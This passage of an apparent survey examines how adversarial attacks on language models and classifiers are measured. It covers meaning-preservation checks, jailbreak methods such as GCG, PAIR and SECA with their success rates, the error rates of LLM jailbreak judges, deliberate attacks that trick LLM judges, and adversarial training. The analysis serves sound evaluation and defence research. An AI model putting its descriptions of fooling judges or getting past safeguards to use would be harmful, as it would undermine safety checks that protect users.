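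The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 on nine combinations of target model and dataset. BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare two texts word by word, scored lower on all nine, between 0.29 and 0.59. BERTScore had done better than the encoder on a fixed test of paraphrases and near-paraphrases made by scrambling words, so a checker that does well on a fixed test may still be easy to exploit when a program searches for its mistakes.

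At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* takes this as a sign that most published successes may be real errors by the target model. But the antonym attack had to replace three words, while a single bad synonym can invalidate an ordinary attack. The comparison shows that getting three antonyms past the checker is harder than fooling a classifier, but it doesn't show how many recorded successes are valid. The human ratings measure that more directly.

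### Using a language model to judge equivalence

Unlike a similarity score, a large language model can follow instructions about what counts as the same meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) used one to judge whether reworded questions were equivalent to the originals. The target models were supposed to answer each question from a passage containing the evidence, and the attacker could change only the question. An attack succeeded if the two questions were equivalent and the model's answer was faithful to the passage for the original question but not for the reworded one.

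Two questions q and q′ are equivalent if each entails the other:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

Testing entailment in both directions matters because a sentence often implies a vaguer one. "Two men are playing football" implies "Some people are playing a sport", so testing only whether the original implies the edited text would let an attacker remove details. Entailment is less clearly defined for questions than for statements, so the judge's instructions list specific requirements. The new question must not omit key information, add irrelevant information or ask for different details, and it must have the same correct answer as the original. The test therefore combines the first two of the five criteria, but it does not check grammar or signs of tampering.

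A reworded question about a converted warehouse in Duisburg easily passes this test. A small model from Google correctly answered that the building was a granary when asked about its "original purpose". When asked about the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, the model answered that the aim was to transform the technology of concrete silos. The passage mentions that technology, but not as the building's purpose.

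#### A cheap test first, a strict test later

Some attacks try thousands of candidates, which makes it impractical to run the judge on each one. For these attacks, Sharma and colleagues required a minimum cosine similarity during the search and applied the judge only to the final result. They also checked how well the similarity test predicted the judge's decision, using an attack that swaps words based on gradients.

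With a minimum similarity of 0.75, the attack appeared to succeed on every question it tried on the Google model, but the judge rejected 93% of the results. With a minimum of 0.99, the apparent success rate was 80% and the final rate was 20%. For a small Llama model, the rates were 83% and 17%. Even at 0.99, the judge rejected at least three-quarters of the apparent successes. Older attacks on classifiers usually rely on the similarity test alone, with much lower minimums.

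Little evidence supports the choice of 0.99. All the reported rates are multiples of about 1/15 for one model and 1/12 or 1/13 for the other, so each rate seems to come from about a dozen questions. A final rate of 20% would then be three successes.

#### Success by method

Sharma and colleagues adapted five existing methods, most of which other researchers had designed to get past models' safeguards. The exception is SECA, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025 to make models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. In SECA, a language model proposes rewordings, a checker discards those that change the meaning or read badly, and the program keeps the ones that most increase the probability of a chosen wrong answer.

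Open-ended questions have no list of wrong answers for an attack to target. Sharma and colleagues therefore had SECA aim for the reply "Unable to answer" on open models, whose output probabilities are visible. On closed models, SECA kept the rewordings whose answers an LLM judge rated least faithful to the passage.

The table gives the average success rate for each method over 15 combinations of model and dataset, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

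| Method | How it changes the question | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Swaps synonyms | 2% (0–11%) | Not tested |
| GCG | Swaps words, guided by gradients | 11% (0–27%) | Not tested |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites it, using feedback | 21% (4–48%) | 27% (12–50%) |
| SECA | A language model proposes rewordings and a checker filters them | 34% (15–61%) | 35% (10–70%) |
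| SRA | Adds up to three short pieces of text at the end | 47% (6–82%) | Not tested |

Rewriting whole questions worked better than swapping words once the edits had to pass a strict test of whether they preserved the question's meaning. Attacks succeeded most often on a dataset whose passages contradict common knowledge by design, where SECA cut the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered faithfully from 72% to 22%.

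SRA is hard to compare with the rest because it adds text instead of rewording it. Sharma and colleagues count the edited text as equivalent to the original because the additions carry no information, but that is debatable. In one case, the addition was the single letter "A" after a question about an earthquake, and a small Llama model responded with a list of multiple-choice options and picked a wrong one. A stray "A" can suggest that a list of options is about to follow, and a reader would notice it.

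#### How far to trust the judge

Two people applied the judge's instructions to 150 of the examples. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether questions were equivalent, the judge agreed with the two people (kappa 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63). The two people's moderate agreement suggests that the instructions leave room for disagreement.

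Among rewordings that the judge accepted, one person agreed about 82% of the time and the other about 89%. The share of valid rewordings could be lower among successful attacks, because PAIR used the same judge to guide its search and to score its final results, so the search could favour rewordings that the judge wrongly accepts. The second-order problem can therefore also arise when a language model replaces the similarity score.

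Some of the printed examples look doubtful. One changes "the initial suspected cause" of an earthquake to "the leading theory" about what triggered it. According to the passage, investigators first suspected one fault and later favoured others, so the initial suspect and the leading theory may differ. Another changes the "total number of shares" to the "total number per share", which is either a different quantity or meaningless.

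The tests were also fairly small. Sharma and colleagues report using 100 examples per dataset, although nearly all the accuracies they give would fit samples of 50 or fewer. They chose small, fast models to limit costs, and leave open whether larger models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness.

### What other model-based ratings measure

Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate the edits made by LBA, their label-only attack, and by rival attacks. They asked it to label each edited text and to say whether it could fully understand the text. They called the share of edited texts that received the original's correct label the "consistency rate". The table gives the results for LBA's edits against a BERT classifier with the smallest number of queries.

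| Texts | GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals | Consistency rate | Fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News stories | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

Guo and colleagues treat a high consistency rate as evidence that the edits preserve the meaning. But the rate measures only whether the label still fits. For example, a news story edited to report the opposite result of a football match would still be about sport. The second measure tests comprehension, and neither measure compares the edited text with the original, so neither can show that the meaning is the same.

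The consistency rate is a useful test of whether edits keep the correct label. LBA succeeded on 90.7% of the short film reviews, but if only 66.2% of those edits kept the correct label, the rate of valid successes is closer to 60%. Similarity scores don't reveal this problem. The average Universal Sentence Encoder similarity for LBA's edits was 0.85 for both short film reviews and news stories, although the edited news stories kept the correct label far more often.

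GPT-4o may itself have been misled by the edits, since LBA fooled a version of it on most short film reviews. Ten volunteers also checked edits made with more queries, labelling 50 edited texts from each of two datasets. They gave the original label to 70.4% of LBA's edits of short film reviews and 90.6% of its edits of long ones. These figures are close to GPT-4o's, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o being misled is the whole explanation.

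Tran (2026), in *perturber*, comes closer to measuring meaning. The paper describes a service from IBM Research that applies one edit at a time from a catalogue of 68, such as adding typos, changing the layout or paraphrasing. These edits become attacks only if someone picks out the ones that mislead a model, because the service does not search for failures. To check the edits, Tran had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same thing.

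A judge could score well on this task by accepting any two texts that look alike, so Tran also reports the edit distance, which measures how much the text changed, to show that the judge accepted substantial changes too. Changes to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation marks all scored 100% for preserved meaning, and edits to words scored 74%. Edits that deliberately changed the content averaged 15%, so the judge was not accepting everything.

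The lower scores are harder to interpret. Edits to individual characters scored poorly, and Tran says this is expected because such edits are meant to disturb the text while leaving it readable. But if readers still recover the same meaning, the judge should have accepted those edits, and its low scores are mistakes. Without ratings from people, there is no way to tell whether a low score reflects a bad edit or a mistake by the judge.

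The judge also wrongly accepted some edits that changed the meaning. For example, it accepted a change from "What is the capital of France" to a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", although the answer to the first is a name and the answer to the second is a reason. The 313 pairs came from only six original texts, so a few errors like this could shift the score for a family of edits.

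## Checking that a new text is valid and that the attack succeeded

A new text has no original from which to take a label, so what looks like an error by the target model may not be one. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics tests, distinguishes real failures, in which the model answers a sound question wrongly, from cases where the scoring program rejects a correct answer and cases where the question or its official answer is defective.

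The main difficulty in checking an attack on a classifier or a question-answering system is establishing the correct answer. Almost any input to a chat assistant is valid, and most of the difficulty there is in judging the reply.

### The author's own answer

The easiest way to get a label is to ask the person who wrote the text, but even experts make mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote research-level questions with known answers. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly. Each mathematician then had to write out a full solution, and several found a mistake in their own work while doing so.

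A later review by language models flagged 16 possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three questions from the set. During further testing, they corrected four more answers. In three of those cases, the corrected answer was the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given, so the model's apparent error was a mistake by the question's author.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose that 5% of the official answers are wrong, and that a model answers half of the sound questions correctly. The model will rarely match a wrong official answer, so nearly all the defective questions survive, along with half of the sound ones. About 10% of the surviving questions are then defective. If the model can answer 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to about 34%, so an author's assurance that a surviving question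 is valid is weaker evidence when the target model is better.

High error rates occur in practice. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used experts and language models to check the 2,500 questions of another hard test, Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the 1,832 repaired or uncertain questions may have had correct answers, because the defects included faulty notation and some questions were outside the reviewers' expertise. But where the original question or answer was wrong, eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the corrected version. Some of this gain could be circular,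 since models also helped find and repair the errors.

When many models choose the same answer and it differs from the official one, their agreement is a useful warning that the official answer is wrong, but not proof. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed in this way. A language model that could search authoritative sources checked 998 of these questions. It found the official answer wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, so the models had usually made the same mistake.

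Scoring programs also introduce errors. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe taking part as attackers in a 2022 workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection, in which people write examples against a live model. They wrote 100 questions about short passages, and the target model had to pick out the words that answered each question. The workshop's platform accepted the model's answer if its F1 score, the measure of word overlap described earlier, was above 40 out of 100.

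| | Annotators judged the model wrong | Annotators judged the model right |
|---|---|---|
| Platform recorded a successful attack | 45 | 2 |
| Platform recorded a failed attack | 10 | 43 |

The success rate was therefore 47% according to the platform and 55% according to the annotators. In one of the attacks that the platform missed, the question was what a film producer was working on. The correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model's answer was only the title of the first film. That title contains four of the seven words in the annotators' answer, which gives an F1 score of about 73. The two false successes occurred because the annotators had marked the wrong words as the answer.

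The 55% figure is also open to bias because the annotators graded their own attacks. For example, they had noticed that the model preferred short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but they wanted a mysterious island somewhere in that ocean. Whether the short answer is wrong depends on how much detail a reader expects.

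Romero Diaz and colleagues also admit many of their successful questions were unnatural. One begins, "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", and continues for another 17 words. Such a question may have a correct answer, but a model's failure on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle questions people really ask.

### Agreement among independent readers

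Other readers can catch an author's mistakes. In the Adversarial NLI project described earlier, readers confirmed only about half of the apparent successes. But a few readers can agree on a label that most people would reject.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 entailment pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second describes her listening to music. Three of the five original labels were "entailment", so that became the official answer. Of the 100 new labels, 93 were "neutral", presumably because someone can wear headphones without listening to music.

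The new majority differed from the old one in 25% of the pairs from Bowman and colleagues' collection and 32% of those from MultiNLI. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose only pairs on which the original labels had split three to two. The changed pairs make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets, which have about 10,000 pairs each. Those are minimum figures, since nobody relabelled the other pairs.

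The researchers also relabelled a complete set of examples for a related task, in which the goal is to choose which of two events better explains how one situation led to another. Each example originally had a single label, and the majority of the new labels differed from it in 10.6% of cases.

Sampling error explains many of these reversals. If 60% of people would call a pair neutral and 40% would call it entailment, a majority of five randomly chosen readers will choose entailment about 32% of the time. With 100 readers, this happens about 2% of the time.

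But more readers can't settle every case. One caption described a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second sentence described the person as falling to safety. The 100 labels split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral". Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for such splits, because the workers had to pass a test first and then correctly labelled about 92% of the hidden test pairs they kept receiving, which had nearly unanimous labels.

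Labellers sometimes disagree because the sentences are unclear. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, a 2022 study of 450 MultiNLI pairs, lists uncertainty about what a sentence means as one source of disagreement. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that some disagreement arises because it is unclear whether both sentences are about the same person or event. For example, "A man is eating soup" and "A man is asleep" contradict each other only if they are about the same man. An author can often fix such a text by stating what the reader should assume.

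These disputes matter more for attacks than for ordinary tests, because a person or program searching for failures will tend to collect texts on which people disagree. The models that Nie and colleagues tried, including BERT and RoBERTa, were nearly perfect on pairs with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on those with low agreement. Requiring nearly unanimous labels would remove most of these disputed texts, but it would take many readers per text and wouldn't help if the readers all lacked the knowledge to answer.

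### Whether people can answer what the model cannot

A reader who sees the author's answer may accept it uncritically, so a stricter check is to give people only the question. If skilled people answer it correctly and models don't, the question is answerable by people.

Counting correct answers is not enough, as Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, point out. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, so many people will give an answer that the author did not intend. A clear but difficult question could have the same share of correct answers. To tell the two apart, Sung and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that considers who answered each question correctly as well as how many did. It estimates the chance of a correct answer as

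p = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. γ is high for a clear question, where skilled people do much better than unskilled ones, and close to zero for an ambiguous question, where success is largely luck.

Their measure, AdvScore, is

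AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The most important term is μ, the estimated chance that a typical skilled person answers correctly minus the chance for a typical skilled model. The discount δ measures how much the estimated chances vary among the most skilled people. The bonus κ equals 1 − e^(−γ) and is larger for questions that better separate skilled from unskilled answerers.

Suppose the person's skill is 1, the model's is 0 and the question's difficulty is 0.5. If γ is 2, the person has a 73% chance of success and the model 27%, so μ is 0.46. With δ at 0.05, the AdvScore is about 0.82. If γ is 0, both have a 50% chance and the score is zero.

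Sung and colleagues intend δ to penalise ambiguous questions, but their formula does this poorly. When γ is close to zero, every expert has an estimated chance of about 50%, so δ is close to zero as well. The ambiguous question's score stays low because μ vanishes, not because of δ. The penalty is also mild, since δ can't exceed 0.5 and so can't reduce a score by more than a third.

After crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions in an earlier trial, Sung and colleagues recruited trivia writers, who could see how models responded as they typed. The writers produced 399 questions. An expert editor checked them, and teams of trivia experts then answered them in competitions against models and flagged bad ones. The 182 questions that remained, called AdvQA, had an average AdvScore of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for Wallace and colleagues' Quizbowl questions. Two other sets scored below zero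 because models answered them better than people did.

The comparison partly reflects who answered the questions. Trivia experts helped test AdvQA, while crowdworkers supplied the human answers for Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions that scored −0.21. One person answered "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, although the question is clear enough.

Scores also fall as models improve. The Quizbowl questions scored highest of the four sets when Sung and colleagues considered only models from 2020, but their score dropped sharply over the next four years. The questions were still as valid as before but had become less effective as attacks.

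The mathematicians' questions became easier for models even faster. In May 2026, ten models tried each of the 100 questions once, and 41 went unsolved. By the end of September, after repeated attempts and tests of newer models, only one remained unsolved. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions with one try at each and 75 with 20 tries, so a single wrong answer does not show that a model cannot solve a question.

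Checking that people can answer a question is a good way to show that it is well posed, but requiring this excludes some valid attacks. A model that gets a research-level question in algebraic geometry wrong has made a mistake, even though few people could answer the question.

### Was the request really harmful?

A request to a chat assistant doesn't need to have a correct answer in this sense, but it must be one that the assistant should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published comparison of attacks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another how adult websites' subscriptions work. Helping with these would not violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies. Of the ten requests in the political category, they found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

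The models in that comparison complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any attack. Some of the apparent weakness in their safeguards may therefore be ordinary helpfulness, just as a model's correct answer can look like a failure when the official answer is wrong.

### Judging the replies

Studies of chat assistants can produce far more replies than people can read, so an LLM judge or a purpose-built classifier usually decides which attacks succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) audited such judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, both on their own and with four kinds of attack, including automated rewriting and repeated random variation.

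The researchers first used one judge, StrongREJECT, to screen every reply, and gave people only the replies it flagged as harmful. They labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a short test labelled the rest. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a label of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Because the scale measured whether the model had complied, a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

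People found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless (78.4%), so nearly four in five of the first judge's apparent successes were false alarms. That share would differ for another mix of attacks and models. The audit gives the two percentages the other way round, apparently by mistake, since it also reports that higher ratings were rarer.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack, which means guessing would score 50%. Three scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. Accuracy varied with the model and the attack. On replies to plain requests, for example, one judge was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

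The judges could be right more than half the time across everything an assistant writes, because the first judge had already removed the replies that looked safe, including most plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. For example, if 900 of 1,000 replies are refusals that a judge recognises correctly, and it is right about half of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95%. The difficult replies still matter most here, because an attack's success rate is calculated by counting flagged replies. The audit can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

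Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose those requests using the judges' accuracy. A test restricted to easily recognised harms could also leave out subtle ones.

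Other tests have had better results. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Most of the replies came from a sample balanced between those the evaluators had flagged and those they had not. The audit did not include many unflagged replies, which probably explains some of the difference.

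### Small error rates and many tries

Even a very accurate judge can be misleading if an attack makes many attempts. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and that an assistant never gives a harmful reply. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

If a single flagged reply counts as success and the judge has a false-positive rate of 2.3%, as in *AI Security Leaderboard*, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests after 43 tries at each. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on similar replies, the false successes will be concentrated in fewer requests.

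One attack in the March audit tried up to 10,000 times per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

### Correcting a success rate

The audit corrects the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. If a study reports a 60% success rate with one reply per request, and half of the flagged replies are harmless, the corrected rate is 0.60 × 0.5, or 30%.

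An attack succeeds if at least one of the flagged replies to a request is harmful. If three replies are flagged and each independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 87.5%. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

Multiplying by precision also ignores the successes that the judge missed. The share of harmful replies that a judge catches is called its recall, and for single replies the full correction is

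true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

The corrected rate of 30% is right only if the judge catches every harmful reply. If it catches three-quarters of them, the true rate is 40%.

An automated judge can miss more successful attacks than it falsely reports. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it reported about 17% too many successes. Three general-purpose language models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. All three therefore reported too few successes, and the one with the lowest recall missed 94% of the successful attacks.

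Precision is hard to carry over from one study to another because it depends on how often attacks succeed. If successes are rare, even a good judge's flags will mostly be false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction based on the judge's two error rates instead. They write about judging correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks:

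true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, and m is the share of harmful replies that it misses. With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, a reported attack success rate of 30% is corrected to about 37%. If the judge instead wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce the reported 30%.

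Researchers have to estimate f and m by having people label a sample of replies. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels would narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points when a judge's f is 30%, its m is 10%, and the reported rate is 30%.

The judge's error rates also have to be right for the particular model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two assistants that each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first assistant and raises more false alarms about the second. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

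*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same labelled sample to correct the results for several models can introduce large errors. The risk is greatest with weak judges, because the denominator 1 − f − m is small. For a judge that scores 54% on a balanced set, the denominator is 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in f could move the corrected rate by as much as 12 points. Having people label the replies would be safer than using a judge that weak.

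### When someone attacks the judge

The judge's errors described so far were accidental, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, studied deliberate attempts to mislead a judge. In their tests, an attacker submits poor work, such as a bad translation or faulty code, and adds or changes text to get a better score. The attacker can't alter the judge or its instructions.

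In tests of 15 attacks and eight defences, judges were vulnerable both when scoring one piece of work and when choosing between two. An attack that combined several simple methods was the most effective overall, ahead of methods that used elaborate searches. The judge's instructions and the choice of model affected the results, but models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage.

No defence was best in every respect. On translation, the defence that blocked the most attacks lowered their success rate from about 60% to 17%, but by Li and colleagues' measure it preserved only 30% of the judge's normal behaviour on honest work. Using another language model to detect tampering preserved 67%, but lowered the success rate only to 27%.

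These judges rated quality, not harm, so the figures don't apply to red teaming. An assistant's reply also usually isn't written to fool the judge. But an attack program can still come to exploit a judge's mistakes, as the red model with the weak detector did. In the March audit, one attack used a judge's scores to guide its search, and the researchers found no clear sign that replies became more harmful over the course of the attacks they tracked.

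## Whether resistance to edits protects against new inputs

Many real attackers can write a text from scratch, but edited texts are much easier to produce because programs can generate them. Developers would therefore save a lot of work if training a model to resist edits also made it resist new inputs. Developers usually teach resistance through adversarial training, in which they attack their own model, label the resulting examples and train the model on them.

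*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared how long different attacks take. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, needed 0.15 seconds per example, and TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, needed 0.7. The gap was far larger for malicious Windows programs. An attack that altered only the numbers a detector receives took 0.002 seconds per example, while one that produced working malicious files took 45 seconds. Human attackers are slower still, and the crowdworkers on Adversarial NLI needed several minutes for each confirmed error.

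### Edits as a stand-in for real attackers

The argument for training on edits depends on three claims:

1. Edits expose the weaknesses that real attackers use.
2. Training a model on edited texts repairs those weaknesses.
3. The repair also works on inputs that look nothing like the edits.

In a short version of the argument, Zhang and colleagues say that edits with invalid words or bad syntax are a poor way to attack a real system, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot them. They consider such edits acceptable only for making a model more robust. If the aim is robustness against real attackers, that defence of unrealistic edits depends on all three claims.

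Some research on edits doesn't aim at security, so it doesn't need to argue that resistance to edits protects against new inputs. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes work on an open scientific puzzle from work on a practical danger. Chen and colleagues complain that most papers on text attacks mix security with other uses, such as evaluating models, explaining them and producing training data.

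### Whether attackers use the same weaknesses

Gilmer and colleagues discuss a common example from image research, in which an attacker puts subtle marks on a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Knocking the sign over would be easier and work every time. They also describe spammers who avoid detection by putting their advertisements in pictures made from scratch, and malware authors who encrypt the harmful part of a program.

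These attackers don't make small edits, but they could still use weaknesses that edits reveal. If a classifier wrongly treats "cunning" as a sign of a bad review, a synonym swap can expose the mistake, and an attacker can then use the word in a new review. The claim requires only that both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness.

But people and programs seem to find different weaknesses. Mozes and colleagues found that TextFooler picks much rarer replacement words than people do. In Adversarial NLI, most of the third-round attacks that an expert studied required outside facts or further reasoning. A program that swaps synonyms isn't designed to introduce a new inference, and it wouldn't produce the insults in Dinan and colleagues' study that were offensive only as replies to an earlier message.

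Edits are a better model of spammers who disguise forbidden words with look-alike letters, because those spammers make edits of the same kind.

### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on texts edited by DeepWordBug or TextFooler, then attacked the classifiers with TextFooler and PWWS, which both swap words for synonyms. The classifiers used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each made one pass through the ordinary training data and four passes through edited texts. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly.

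| Texts | Edits used in training | No attack | TextFooler attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Tweets, offensive or not | None | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| Tweets, offensive or not | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| Tweets, offensive or not | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
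| News stories | None | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| News stories | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| News stories | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Training on edits helped in every case, but only partly. Even the film-review classifier trained on TextFooler's edits classified only 17.7% of texts correctly when TextFooler attacked it. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings protected less against synonym swaps than training on synonym swaps did, even with 20 passes instead of 5.

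Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug unrealistic and the two synonym attacks realistic. A spelling and grammar service caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful edits but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. But Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's synonyms often change the meaning, so passing that check is weak evidence of realism. All three attacks edit existing texts, so the experiment can show whether resistance to one kind of edit carries over to another, but not whether it carries over to new inputs.

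#### Different results for network traffic and malware

The same study repeated the comparison on detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and on a detector of malicious Windows programs. In both cases, the attack that needed less computation changed the numbers describing an input without ensuring that any real traffic or program could have those numbers.

After training on these impossible examples, one botnet detector caught all the traffic disguised by a realistic attack, up from none, and two others improved from 84.9% and 70.8% to 100%. For malware, the same method raised accuracy against a realistic attack only from 76.3% to 76.8%, while training on the realistic attack's own examples raised it to 95.2%. Using four times as many impossible examples made no difference.

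Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing how the attacks move an example within the model's representation. They measured how closely the direction of the low-compute attacks matched that of the realistic ones, with a score of 1 meaning the directions were identical. The average score was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, 0.89 and 0.92 for the two text datasets they measured, and only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware attack also moved examples much further.

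This fits the failure on malware, but it doesn't explain why text gained less protection than botnets. The film reviews scored 0.89 and gained a little protection, while one botnet detector scored 0.88 and gained complete protection. Two other differences may explain this. Both botnet attacks concentrated on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port. In the text experiment, TextFooler's examples were more widely scattered than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug's misspellings left more of TextFooler's examples uncovered.

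### From edits to new inputs

In image research, Song and colleagues generated new digits that fooled classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small edits. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, got a similar result by training a generator to attack a particular classifier. When that classifier had such a guarantee, people gave the intended label to 80% of the generated digits that fooled it.

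Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test for text in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. They trained a classifier, a large version of BERT, on ordinary entailment pairs and about 16,900 human-written examples from the first round of Adversarial NLI. They then added machine-made examples to the training data and tested the classifier on human attacks from all three rounds. The classifier saw no second-round or third-round attacks during training.

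Some of the added examples came from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which edited the first-round sentences. Others came from two methods that imitate human attackers:

- In direct imitation, a language model called T5 receives the passage and a label, and learns to write the sentence that the human attacker wrote for them.
- In imitation with controlled exploration, or ICE, a small classifier also steers T5 towards the intended label as it writes each word. The result often recombines phrases from earlier attacks. For example, one attack about a county's population and another about a ski resort became a sentence about the ski resort's population.

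T5 performed about as well on the task as the target, so the gains are unlikely to come from transferring knowledge from a stronger model. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Examples added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler's edits | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack's edits | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
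| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE, from human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on word substitutions made the classifier less accurate on the first two rounds and barely changed its accuracy on the third. Training on imitations of human attacks improved it on all three. Sinha and colleagues emphasise the gains from whichever imitation method did better in each round, which was ICE for the rises to 50.1% and 43.4% and direct imitation for the rise to 40.2%. These gains are large, but accuracy started low, and the best classifier still got more than half of the later attacks wrong.

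Incorrect labels are one possible reason for the harm from TextFooler. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found that the label was correct for 51% of TextFooler's, 78% of ICE's and 39% of those from direct imitation. Direct imitation still helped, so label quality can't fully explain the harm. Attack success can't fully explain it either, because among correctly labelled examples, those from TextFooler fooled the classifier trained on round 1 in 98% of cases, more often than those from either imitation method.

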